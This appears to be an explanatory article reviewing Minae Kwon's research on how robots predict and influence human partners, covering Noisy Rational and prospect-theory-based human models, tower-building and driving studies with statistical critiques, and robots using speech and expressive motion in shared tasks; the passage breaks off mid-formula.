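# Minae Kwon's human-robot interaction research on modeling and influencing human partners

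## Kwon's research and two models of how people choose

Minae Kwon is a computer scientist whose early research was in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together. She was a doctoral student at Stanford University, where the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh advised her. She spent the summer of 2021 at Facebook AI Research, working on language agents for the Diplomacy-playing program Cicero, and the autumn of 2022 with DeepMind's Game Theory and Multiagent Team. Her page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists publications from 2016 to 2024. Four of the listed papers, from 2018 to 2020, and a 2021 extension of one of them are about predicting what a robot's human partner will do next and how the robot can change that behavior.

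Predicting a human partner and influencing one are different tasks. A robot that only predicts takes its partner's behaviour as given and plans around it. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) opens with a self-driving car that wants to turn left while an oncoming human driver approaches a yellow light. Whether the turn is safe depends on whether the driver brakes, and the car does not try to make the driver brake. To influence its partner, a robot chooses an action for the effect it will have on them. It might speak, move in a way that shows what it cannot do, or set off towards a goal to get others to follow. The robot therefore has to predict how its partner would respond to each action it could take. The 2018 papers, on speech and on expressive motion, address this problem for one partner. The 2019 paper addresses it for teams, using a diagram of who is following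 whom, called a leader-follower graph.

Both jobs start from a human model, which is a formula or learned program that a robot uses to predict what a person will do. The 2020 paper compares two such models.

### The Noisy Rational model

In one of the paper's test cases, a person and a robot arm build a tower out of five cups. A stable tower takes more effort but never falls, and it earns 20 points. An unstable one is quicker to build and earns 105 points, but it collapses 80% of the time. A fallen tower earns nothing, according to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study. The robot has to guess which tower the person has in mind, or it may reach for the cup the person wants.

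The expected reward of an action is its average payoff, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If action $a$ has $K$ possible outcomes, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, then

$$R(a) = p_1R_1 + p_2R_2 + \dots + p_KR_K.$$

The stable tower has an expected reward of 20, while the unstable tower has an expected reward of 0.2 × 105 + 0.8 × 0 = 21. A person who wants the highest average score should build the unstable tower, though the difference is small. The stable tower is suboptimal because its expected reward is lower.

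Nobody who has watched people make decisions would build a robot on the assumption that they always pick the 21. People run out of time, miscalculate and slip. The usual remedy in robotics is the Noisy Rational model, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\theta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta R(a')}}$$

The denominator sums over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient is $\theta \geq 0$. At $\theta = 0$, the person is equally likely to pick any action. As $\theta$ grows, choices follow reward more closely, and in the limit the person always takes the best action.

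For the two towers the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{unstable})}{P(\text{stable})} = e^{\theta(21-20)} = e^{\theta}$$

Since $\theta$ cannot be negative, $e^\theta$ is never below 1, so the Noisy Rational model never makes the stable tower the likelier choice. It gives the unstable tower a probability of 52% at $\theta = 0.1$, 73% at $\theta = 1$, and more than 99% at $\theta = 5$. Yet most people choose the stable tower, and participants in the in-person study built it in 75% of trials. The model comes closest to predicting this at $\theta = 0$, where it gives each tower a probability of 50%.

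Kwon and colleagues describe this as an inability to model suboptimal people at all, which is a little too strong. At $\theta = 1$, the model still assigns the stable tower a 27% probability. But it represents that 27% as error around the right answer, and this kind of error can never make the worse option the majority choice. The model works well enough when one action is plainly better and most people take it, but it fails when most people choose the option with the lower average reward.

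### The Risk-Aware model

To represent this tendency, Kwon and colleagues kept the choice formula but changed its inputs. Their Risk-Aware model replaces the true rewards and probabilities with distorted ones. The distortions come from cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) to describe how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Kwon and colleagues build the model in five steps.

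It begins with a value function, which turns a reward $R$ into a perceived value:

$$\text{gains and zero: } v(R) = R^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{losses: } v(R) = -\lambda\,|R|^{\beta}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ (for gains) and $\beta$ (for losses) lie between 0 and 1. The lower they are, the more large amounts shrink relative to small ones. A gain of 105 points is 5.25 times as large as a gain of 20, but it feels 4.3 times as large with $\alpha = 0.88$ and only 2.7 times as large with $\alpha = 0.6$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily losses count relative to gains. Values above 1 produce loss aversion, and Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate was 2.25. When they offered people bets with an even chance of winning or losing, people accepted only if the possible win was at least about twice the possible loss.

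A weighting function then distorts probabilities. For gains it is

$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and for losses, $w^{-}(p)$, it has the same shape with a parameter $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1, small probabilities grow and large ones shrink: with the 1992 median of $\gamma = 0.61$, a 20% chance counts as 26% and an 80% chance as 61%.

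The model does not apply this function to each outcome separately, and the reason is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a gamble pays 105 points with probability 0.1, 104 points with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. It is slightly worse than a gamble that pays 105 with probability 0.2. But small probabilities grow most, so separate weighting would give each 10% chance a weight of 0.19, or 0.37 together, against 0.26 for the single 20% chance, and the worse gamble would score higher. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this by distorting cumulative probabilities. For gains the model ranks outcomes from best to worst and gives each one the amount it adds to the distorted running total:

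$$\pi_1 = w^{+}(p_1), \qquad \pi_2 = w^{+}(p_1 + p_2) - w^{+}(p_1), \qquad \dots$$

The two 10% chances now get weights of 0.19 and 0.07, which add up to 0.26 as they should. For losses, the running total starts from the worst outcome and uses $w^-$.

Kwon and colleagues then added a step of their own, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights so that the distorted probabilities of each action add up to 1. If an action can bring only gains or only losses, the division has no effect, because the weights already add up to 1. If it can bring either, the division makes the Risk-Aware model slightly different from the 1992 theory. Under the 1992 medians, for example, an even chance of winning or losing gets a weight of about 0.42 for the win and 0.45 for the loss. These add up to 0.87, so the division raises them to 0.48 and 0.52. The ratio between the weights stays the same, but the gamble's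 total value, good or bad, becomes larger relative to a sure thing.

Last comes the choice rule. Writing $\bar\pi_i$ for the rescaled weights, the perceived reward of an action is

$$R^{\text{CPT}}(a) = \bar\pi_1 v(R_1) + \dots + \bar\pi_K v(R_K)$$

and this number takes the place of $R(a)$ in the Noisy Rational formula, with $\theta$ doing the same work as before. The person in this model is as noisy as the Noisy Rational person, but the noise surrounds a distorted estimate. If the distorted estimate ranks the stable tower higher, the stable tower becomes the likelier choice.

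When $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ all equal 1, the Risk-Aware model applies no distortions and reduces to the Noisy Rational model. With its best-fitting parameters, it therefore fits any set of choices at least as well as the Noisy Rational model, but it has six parameters instead of one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that with too little data, a robot could fit the extra parameters to chance patterns in the sample. The robot must also know the true rewards and probabilities before it can distort them.

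In a task with several moves, each outcome is a new situation that may lead to more reward. Kwon and colleagues' general formulation therefore replaces the reward for each outcome with the value of the new situation, which is the total reward the person can still collect from there. It treats the robot's action as another thing the person is unsure about. The person may have some idea of what the robot will do or may consider all its actions equally likely. Because the person and robot move at the same time, the robot cannot influence the choice it is predicting.

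### The two towers again

Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters for gains were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.61$. With these, the 20 certain points have a perceived value of $20^{0.88}$, or about 14.0. The 105 points have a perceived value of about 60.1, which is multiplied by the distorted probability of 0.261 to give the unstable tower a value of about 15.7. Since this is still higher than 14.0, a robot using these parameters would make the same wrong guess as a Noisy Rational robot.

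With $\alpha$ lowered to 0.6 and $\gamma$ unchanged, the values are about 6.0 for the stable tower and 4.3 for the unstable one. At $\theta = 1$, the model then predicts that people choose the stable tower about 86% of the time.

| Model and parameters | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower | Predicted share choosing stable tower, at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Rational | 20 | 21 | 27% |
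| Risk-Aware, α = 0.88, γ = 1 (true probabilities) | 14.0 | 12.0 | 88% |
| Risk-Aware, α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 (1992 medians) | 14.0 | 15.7 | 15% |
| Risk-Aware, α = 0.6, γ = 0.61 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 86% |

The two distortions have opposite effects here. The value function shrinks the larger reward, which favours the stable tower. The expected rewards are so close that, without probability weighting, an $\alpha$ of 0.96 would be enough to make the stable tower the preferred choice. The weighting function inflates the 20% chance of success, which favours the unstable tower. With $\gamma$ at 0.61, $\alpha$ has to fall to about 0.81 before the preference switches to the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues attribute the Noisy Rational model's failure to its untransformed probabilities, but that seems wrong for these payoffs, because transforming the rewards produces the cautious choice and transforming the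 probabilities works against it.

The 1992 median parameters do much better on the example in the paper's abstract, a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130 dollars. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 104 dollars, but the sure 100 dollars has the higher perceived value, about 57.5 against 44.0. The weighting function reduces the 80% chance, so both distortions now favour caution. This is part of what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern, in which people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, with the tendencies reversed for losses. A 20% chance of a gain is close to the point where people switch from one tendency to the other. In their data, the median sum that people treated as equal to a 25% chance of 100 dollars was 25 dollars, the same as its expected value.

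Cumulative prospect theory can therefore predict either tower, depending on the fitted parameters. If people build the stable tower, the robot learns this by watching them and then expresses it in the theory's terms. It cannot determine $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ separately from one observed percentage, since many combinations yield the same 75%. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their median parameters from 25 graduate students, called the estimation "problematic", and did not present the medians as constants of human nature. They inferred each gamble's cash value to a student from a series of choices between the gamble and sure amounts. For the six gambles that they repeated in a later session, the two sets of inferred values correlated at only 0.55 on average.

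Loss aversion, probably the best-known part of the theory, plays no role in the calculation because Kwon and colleagues' formula measures gains and losses from a score of zero. A fallen tower scores zero and $v(0)$ is zero, so $\lambda$ does not affect the result. If a builder already thought of the 20 safe points as hers, she would feel a collapse as a loss of 20, and with the 1992 parameters she would refuse the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for such differences in a preliminary "framing" stage of choice, for which they had no formal theory.

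### Attitudes to risk, or trouble valuing gambles

Economists disagree about what these parameters measure, which matters if a robot has to reuse them across tasks. If a low $\alpha$ reflects a person's attitude to risk, it should still apply when the person faces a different gamble. If it reflects the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth, showing the person each tower's average score might change their choice and make the robot's prediction wrong.

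Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, argued that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes people make when a gamble is hard to evaluate. He described gambles as sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In a lottery, the participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. In what Oprea called a deterministic mirror, the participant receives the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100. If ninety boxes hold 25 dollars each and ten are empty, the lottery gives a 90% chance of 25 dollars and the mirror gives a certain 22.50. The mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything but 22.50 is a mistake. In the main experiment, with 184 participants, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who strayed further from expected value in one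 kind of task also did so in the other. By Oprea's classification, only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

Participants may not have understood what a mirror was. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as pricing a 10% chance of 25 dollars above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can also resemble the fourfold pattern, because someone who picks a price near the middle of the scale will overvalue the 10% chance and undervalue the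 90% chance without having any attitude to either.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the reversal depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average mirror valuation departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task, and errors in mirrors still predicted errors in lotteries. He also objected to excluding three quarters of the sample, writing that the questions were meant to train people and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through them. On the first point, both sides describe the same data correctly. The typical participant with no comprehension errors priced mirrors properly, but a sizeable minority erred, mostly in one direction.

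Simonsohn's point about careless answers applies less to the tower task, because the builder picks one of two options and names no price. Random answers to a two-way choice move the split towards 50:50, as the Noisy Rational model predicts at $\theta = 0$, so they cannot produce a large majority for the stable tower. But a shared rule of thumb could, and Oprea's argument is more about rules of thumb than random error. The evidence from two-way choices is mixed. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, while Simonsohn points to an experiment by George Wu that found large differences.

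Some of the disagreement is about wording. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that the same distortions can occur without risk, but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had derived these distortions from general principles of perception in 1979 and had never called them rational, so in Wakker's view complexity helps explain probability weighting and loss aversion but does not replace them. Oprea seems to hold a similar view. In his *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he denied that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he called a descriptive theory. A robot that only needs to predict which cup a person will reach for can use a descriptive theory whatever its psychological basis, as long as the task stays the same.

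The largest test so far favours attitudes to risk as the explanation for cautious choices, at least for small stakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which more than 4,000 participants faced both risky tasks and similar tasks without risk. They either made the absence of risk more conspicuous or set aside the tasks that participants had misunderstood. With both methods, aversion to small risks stayed strong in the risky tasks and fell sharply in the risk-free ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty alone makes people cautious. But the experiments also showed that checks on understanding miss a substantial fraction of bad choices even when no risk is involved, so some cautious choices may still be mistakes.

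## Robots that expect people to avoid risk

The Risk-Aware model helps a robot only if people often choose the option with the lower expected reward. Kwon and colleagues looked for such choices in an online driving survey and in the tower task. They then had people build towers alongside a robot.

### The yellow light

Thirty people in the United States took the driving survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions stated the chance, some conveyed it through other drivers' experience (for example, the light had turned red for 19 of the 380 previous cars that accelerated), and some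 gave no number. Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then without one.

Kwon and colleagues designed the survey so that accelerating was the better choice at 5%, where the ticket costs $25 on average, and stopping was the better choice at 95%, where it costs $475. Most participants stopped in both cases. In a 2021 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues report that between 55% and 80% of participants stopped in each of the eight conditions where they had some information about the odds.

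Half of these majorities are slim. With 30 participants, 57% is 17 people against 13. If drivers in general were evenly split, there would still be a 29% chance that at least 17 in a sample of 30 would stop. The eight results are also not independent, because the same people answered under every condition. Participants do seem to have understood the task, since they chose the better option in 93% of trials where it was far better than the other.

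Prospect theory can explain why drivers would stop at a 5% chance of a red light, because in the theory people overweight small probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median parameters for losses, a 5% chance counts as about 11%. A driver would then stop whenever the late fine was below about $41, although accelerating is cheaper on average for any fine above $25. In the model that Kwon and colleagues fitted to the survey, drivers also overestimated the chance of a red light, and they disliked running it more than the ticket justified. At 95%, the same parameters predict the opposite mistake, because the chance counts as only 85%. A driver facing a late fine of between $416 and $475 would gamble on making the light. The survey showed no such recklessness, and drivers in the fitted model were roughly risk-neutral at 95%.

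For a self-driving car waiting to turn left, the more accurate model could be the more dangerous one. At a 5% chance of red, a car that acts on the likelier choice would wait under the Noisy Rational model, which predicts that the oncoming driver will accelerate, but would turn under the Risk-Aware model, which predicts that the driver will stop. At least a fifth of participants accelerated in every condition, which makes turning across traffic too risky. A car that took into account how harmful a crash would be would wait under either model. The survey did not test this, since it only asked people what they would do.

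### How close the predictions came

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the participants' choices and scored them by log KL divergence. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed shares. If a share $p_i$ of people chose option $i$, and the model gave that option a probability of $q_i$, then

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

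$D$ is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. Kwon and colleagues report the logarithm of $D$, and a lower (more negative) score is better.

In the driving survey, the Risk-Aware model averaged −5.7 and the Noisy Rational model −3.3, where lower is better. For scale, if 70% of drivers stop, a prediction of 66% scores close to −5.7 and a prediction of 57% scores about −3.3. The Risk-Aware model's advantage came from the 5% conditions. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models were about equally accurate.

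The gap between the two models was much wider for the towers. Fifty people took part online, 14 of them Stanford affiliates and the rest from Mechanical Turk. They learned the rewards and watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stayed up in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower in only one. When asked which tower they would build, 84% chose the stable one. The Risk-Aware model scored −8.7, which corresponds to a prediction within one percentage point of the true share, while the Noisy Rational model scored −1.3.

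A coin flip would have done about as well as the Noisy Rational model. It gives each tower a probability of 50%, so

$$D = 0.84\,\ln\frac{0.84}{0.5} + 0.16\,\ln\frac{0.16}{0.5} \approx 0.253, \qquad \ln 0.253 \approx -1.4$$

The Noisy Rational model did slightly worse than a coin flip because it gave the unstable tower a little more than half the probability. A coin flip's score depends heavily on the size of the majority. It scores about −4.6 against a 57/43 split, so a model that predicted close to 50% was not far wrong where drivers were almost evenly divided.

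### Building towers with the robot

Ten members of the Stanford community then built towers with a Fetch robot, which has one arm with seven joints. Six had worked with the robot before. Each did ten practice trials, five with each human model in random order, then one recorded trial with each model. Although Kwon and colleagues encouraged them to score as many points as they could, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

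With the Noisy Rational model, the robot first reached for the cup that suited the unstable tower. The person often wanted the same cup, so the robot had to back off and plan a new movement. With the Risk-Aware model, it reached for a cup that helped with the stable tower. Teams finished sooner with the Risk-Aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05), and its arm travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24, reported as p < .05). The distance result is borderline, because a t of 2.24 with nine degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p of 0.052, so it is significant at the .05 level only in a one-sided test.

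The study uses the length of the robot arm's path as a proxy for safety. Stanford AI Lab explains that the robot had to plan longer paths when it got in the person's way, so a shorter path indicates less interference. Path length is a reasonable measure of interference but only an indirect measure of safety, because it does not record how close the arm came to a hand, how fast it was moving or whether it touched anyone.

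Participants felt that they had worked more efficiently with the Risk-Aware robot (t(9) = 3.01, p < .05) and leaned towards preferring it (t(9) = 2.09, p < .07). They also rated it higher for how enjoyable it was, how well it understood them and how well it predicted their choices, but these differences were not statistically significant. One participant complained that the Noisy Rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

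### Fitted and scored on the same choices

The accuracy scores are less impressive than they look, because Kwon and colleagues tested the models on the same choices they had fitted them to. This kind of test favors the Risk-Aware model, which has more parameters. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and note that both models learned from the same amount of data. That is fair, but the Risk-Aware model is still more flexible.

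With two options, the difference between the models is that only the Risk-Aware model can match a majority choosing the worse one. It therefore fits better whenever such a majority appears, by a margin that depends mainly on the majority's size. Kwon and colleagues ran a follow-up with simulated humans who differed in how often they accelerated when there was a 95% chance of a red light. The Risk-Aware model fitted all of them, while the Noisy Rational model fitted only those who mostly stopped. This confirms how the formulas behave but is not evidence about real drivers.

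Another problem is that the p-values come from tests that count sets of model parameters instead of participants. For the online tower study, which had 50 participants, Kwon and colleagues report t(29) = −13.1, p < .001. A paired t-test has one degree of freedom fewer than it has pairs, so this test compared 30 pairs. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws many parameter sets and favours those that explain the data well, and they kept 30 sets. The other tests follow the same pattern, with 59 degrees of freedom for two tower studies, 119 for four driving conditions and 239 for eight. Kwon and colleagues could have drawn 3,000 sets and obtained far smaller p-values without adding any participants. The tests show that the two fitted models make different predictions, but they give very little evidence about whether the result would hold for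 new people.

A simpler test does support the main finding for the towers. If people chose the stable tower at most half the time, as the Noisy Rational model predicts, the probability of 42 or more out of 50 choosing it would be less than one in a million. So the Noisy Rational model, given these rewards and probabilities, is wrong about the tower task. I would not extend that conclusion to the whole driving survey, because some of its majorities are too small to rule out an even split.

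But rejecting the Noisy Rational model does not establish prospect theory, because neither was compared with a robot that only counts people's past choices. After seeing 42 of 50 people choose the stable tower, such a robot would predict 84% and match the data exactly without any theory of risk. In the laboratory, it would also have reached for the right cup most of the time. Prospect theory can predict better than counting only when the rewards or probabilities change and the old counts no longer apply.

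### The mazes

Kwon and colleagues did run one study of this kind, described in the appendix. Seventeen people played two maze games. Each maze came in two versions with the same walls but different rewards, and players could see both. They knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first version and a 5% chance of being in the second, and they had two minutes to choose a route to one of two goals. The researchers fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict that person's route through the other. The Risk-Aware model predicted the new routes better (p < .05 in a paired test across players).

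This is the best evidence in the paper for the Risk-Aware model, despite the small sample, because extra parameters can easily worsen a model's predictions for a maze it has not seen. Most players also took the risk in one choice and avoided it in another. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen took a safe 0.9 points, with a 5% chance of 0.1 more, over 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the risky option was worth about 1.1 on average. A robot that expected everyone to avoid risk would get the first choice wrong, but a model in which people overweight the 5% chance accounts for both.

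A hurried player who went for the largest number on the screen and avoided the most negative one would make the same two choices. Kwon and colleagues say that the time limit pushed players towards rough calculations. The study compared the Risk-Aware model only with the Noisy Rational one, so its results don't favour prospect theory over a rule of thumb like this.

### Learning the odds by trying

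The laboratory participants learned how often the towers fell by building them, which matters because the expected rewards were close. The unstable tower is the better choice only if it stands more than 19% of the time (20 divided by 105), and its true rate was 20%. A builder who put the chance at 18% would be right to choose the stable tower.

Ten practice trials are too few to reliably reveal a difference that small. Suppose a participant built the unstable tower in five of them. It would fall every time with 33% probability, and a participant who saw this would have a good reason to avoid it without distorting anything. It would stand exactly once with 41% probability, making the two towers look almost equally good. If participants who never saw it stand all chose the stable tower, those who saw it stand once split evenly, and the rest chose the unstable tower, 53% would build the stable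 one. Bad luck in practice could therefore produce a small majority for the stable tower, though probably not the 75% that Kwon and colleagues observed.

Psychologists have also found that people who read the odds tend to overweight rare outcomes, whereas people who learn by trying often act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their parameters from stated odds. Their weighting formula overweights a 20% chance unless $\gamma$ falls below about 0.4, so it poorly fits a builder who has come to think that the unstable tower hardly ever stands. The model can still match that builder's choices, but it would do so by shrinking the value of the 105 points, and the error would carry over to the next task. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn the collapse rate from earlier trials, but the person chooses based on their own estimate, which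 may be quite different.

### Later tests with robots

Other groups have since tried prospect theory in different tasks, with less clear results. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people at a university to imagine shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants chose between a slow path with little risk of being coughed on, a fast path with the most risk, and one in between. They leaned towards the riskier paths, with choices averaging 0.60 on a scale from 0 for the safest to 1 for the riskiest.

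Suresh and colleagues, who presented the work at a robotics conference in 2024, concluded that prospect theory fitted these choices best. Its average deviation from participants' choices was 0.20, compared with 0.40 for expected risk and 0.30 for conditional value at risk, a measure based only on the worst outcomes. But their scoring method guaranteed that neither alternative could score better than prospect theory. They calculated each participant's deviation from three patterns of behaviour: expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive. They gave expected risk the deviation from the first pattern, conditional value at risk the smaller of the first two deviations, and prospect theory the smallest of all three, because it can represent all three patterns. The result shows that people differ, which is useful to know, but it does not show that prospect theory would predict anyone's next path.

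In the paper, participants' self-rated appetite for risk and the riskiness of their preferred paths both averaged about 0.6, with no significant difference (p = 0.544). These averages do not really support the claim in UC San Diego's own article, *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, that people underestimated how much risk they would take. The two measures were also unrelated from person to person, so a robot could not have used the questionnaire to predict who would take the risky path.

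In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people push a robot's handle towards a target. The robot either helped or shoved the handle sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a shove, from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace. Five braced almost regardless of the odds, while the other five braced more often as a shove became more likely.

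A plain logistic regression, which draws an S-shaped curve through the data, described these choices about as well as prospect theory did. This comparison is more informative than it sounds. In the model that Lin and colleagues used, success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and bracing has an effort cost $C$. Without any distortion of the probability $p$ of a shove, the chance that a person braces is

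$$P(\text{brace}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta(2p - C)}}$$

This is a logistic curve in $p$, so for the five people who adjusted to the odds, the regression is equivalent to a Noisy Rational model with an effort cost. Prospect theory's distorted probabilities added little. The fitted weighting parameters also changed considerably with the starting values of the fitting procedure, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the small dataset.

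Lin and colleagues noticed that these five people typically braced in fewer than 10% of trials when the chance of a shove was 10%. They took this as a sign that people underestimate small risks, which would be the reverse of the usual prospect theory pattern. But someone who understands the odds and finds bracing tiring would never brace at 10%, so the result may not reflect a misperception. Some participants also said they had based their choices on what happened in earlier trials, even though the odds were on the screen.

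Two more recent projects address partners whose attitude to risk the robot does not know in advance. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that works out its partner's attitude to risk during the task and adapts to it. In simulations, it coordinated better with risk-sensitive partners than an agent that assumed its partner was rational did. The partners were simulated humans, so the study shows that the method can recover the kind of bias it was designed to detect. Real partners may base their choices on effort or on the last few trials, as some of Lin and colleagues' participants did.

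In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned from predicting people's choices to learning what they want. Their robot learns a reward function for moving among people by asking which of two uncertain outcomes a user prefers. Suppose a user rejects a fast route because they overweight a small chance of collision. A robot that assumes people weigh probabilities accurately may conclude that the user considers collisions far worse than they do. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, learners based on prospect theory recovered reward functions that led to substantially better decisions than those recovered by learners based on expected utility. The mistake matters more here than in the tower task because the robot will apply the wrong reward function in situations where the odds are different.

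## Influencing one partner through speech and movement

The tower-building robot predicted which cup its partner wanted and kept out of the way, but it never tried to persuade anyone to build the other tower. In two papers from 2018, a robot tries to change what its partner does or believes, using speech in one and arm movement in the other.

### When to push and when to speak

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues had a person and a robot named HERB carry a table out of a room. HERB can go out facing the door or facing away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's front camera can then see the exit. The person doesn't know this and may try to turn the table the other way, in which case the table doesn't move.

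Nikolaidis had found in earlier work that a robot that always insisted on its plan would persuade some people and lose the trust of others. The robot therefore needs a model of its partner to decide how long to insist. In this model, the person is following one of two plans, rotating the table clockwise or counterclockwise. Their adaptability is the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement, and their compliance is the probability that they switch after a spoken command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise".

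The robot cannot observe either number. It starts with estimates based on earlier participants, most of whom switched as soon as the robot gave a command, and revises these estimates as it watches its current partner. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The better orientation earns 20 points and the worse one 15, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

A simplified calculation shows how these numbers work. Suppose the robot can either give in now, for 15 points, or try once more and then go along with whatever the person does. If the person switches with probability $p$, trying once more is worth

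$$0.9\,\big(20p + 15(1-p)\big)$$

which is more than 15 when $p$ is above one third. The robot should therefore keep pushing if adaptability is above a third, speak if compliance is above a third and higher than adaptability, and otherwise give in. Trust has no place in this calculation. The robot yields to a stubborn partner because a stalemate earns nothing, and Nikolaidis and colleagues checked afterwards, with a questionnaire, whether people still trusted it.

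The robot's other kind of utterance names no action and is a statement about itself: "I think I know the best way of doing the task." In the model, this statement makes the person more adaptable, and so more likely to go along the next time the robot pushes. To estimate this effect, Nikolaidis and colleagues had people do the task in silence and then again with the statement at the start. Adaptability rose sharply (F(1,39) = 45.59, p < .001). But no comparison group did the second round in silence, so part of the increase may have come from having worked with the robot before.

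### What people did when the robot spoke

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the main experiment online with 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They excluded those who already preferred the robot's orientation, failed an attention check or gave incomplete data, which left 151. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. Each worked with one of three robots, none of which could choose between a command and a statement about itself. The researchers tested other wordings of the statement in two follow-up studies with 52 people each.

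| What the robot could say | Share who switched to its plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| A command to turn the table its way | 100% |
| Follow-up: "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Follow-up: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |

The command did significantly better than both silence (p < .001) and the first statement (p = .003). The first statement did not do significantly better than silence.

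The 100% is a little less striking than it looks. The robot spoke only if the person had not already switched after the first disagreement, so some people in this group never heard a command. With roughly 50 people in the group, the result is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. Switching took only one click, and participants were probably not strongly attached to the other plan, since the researchers had encouraged it by starting the table slightly turned in that direction.

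Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude from the follow-ups that a concrete reason works better than a bare assurance. When the robot gave the camera explanation, 49 of 52 people switched, compared with 42 of 53 when it said "I think I know the best way" (p = .024). But about 47 of 52 switched when the robot dropped "I think", so it is unclear whether people responded to the reason or to the robot sounding less unsure. Both follow-up groups were also tested later than the group they were compared with, so people were not randomly assigned to what they heard.

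The participants' comments are better evidence that the reason mattered. One person who heard about the camera remarked that the robot "couldn't see if he moved backwards". Another, whose robot claimed to know best, wrote that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people could not check this claim. They contrast this with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which messages about why a car was acting improved driving and messages about what it was doing made driving worse. The messages about why, such as "There is an obstacle ahead", described something the driver could see.

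Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings of the commanding and silent robots were equivalent to within half a point. The test did not establish the same equivalence for the robot that thought it knew best, but that does not show that participants trusted it less. The paper's conclusion that this robot "did not retain human trust" therefore goes further than its data. The camera explanation seemed to raise trust compared with the first statement, but the difference was not significant (p = .095).

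### Acting out a failure

If a robot stops because it cannot do its task, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy, an onlooker may think that it has crashed or is waiting for permission. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the robot keep its hand on the cup and move the rest of its body as if it were lifting.

They treated this as an optimization problem. Let $\xi = (\xi_0, \xi_1, \dots, \xi_T)$ be the sequence of the robot's joint positions over time, $x_f$ the point where its hand gets stuck, and $x_d$ the point the hand would have reached if the task had succeeded. The robot looks for the motion that minimizes

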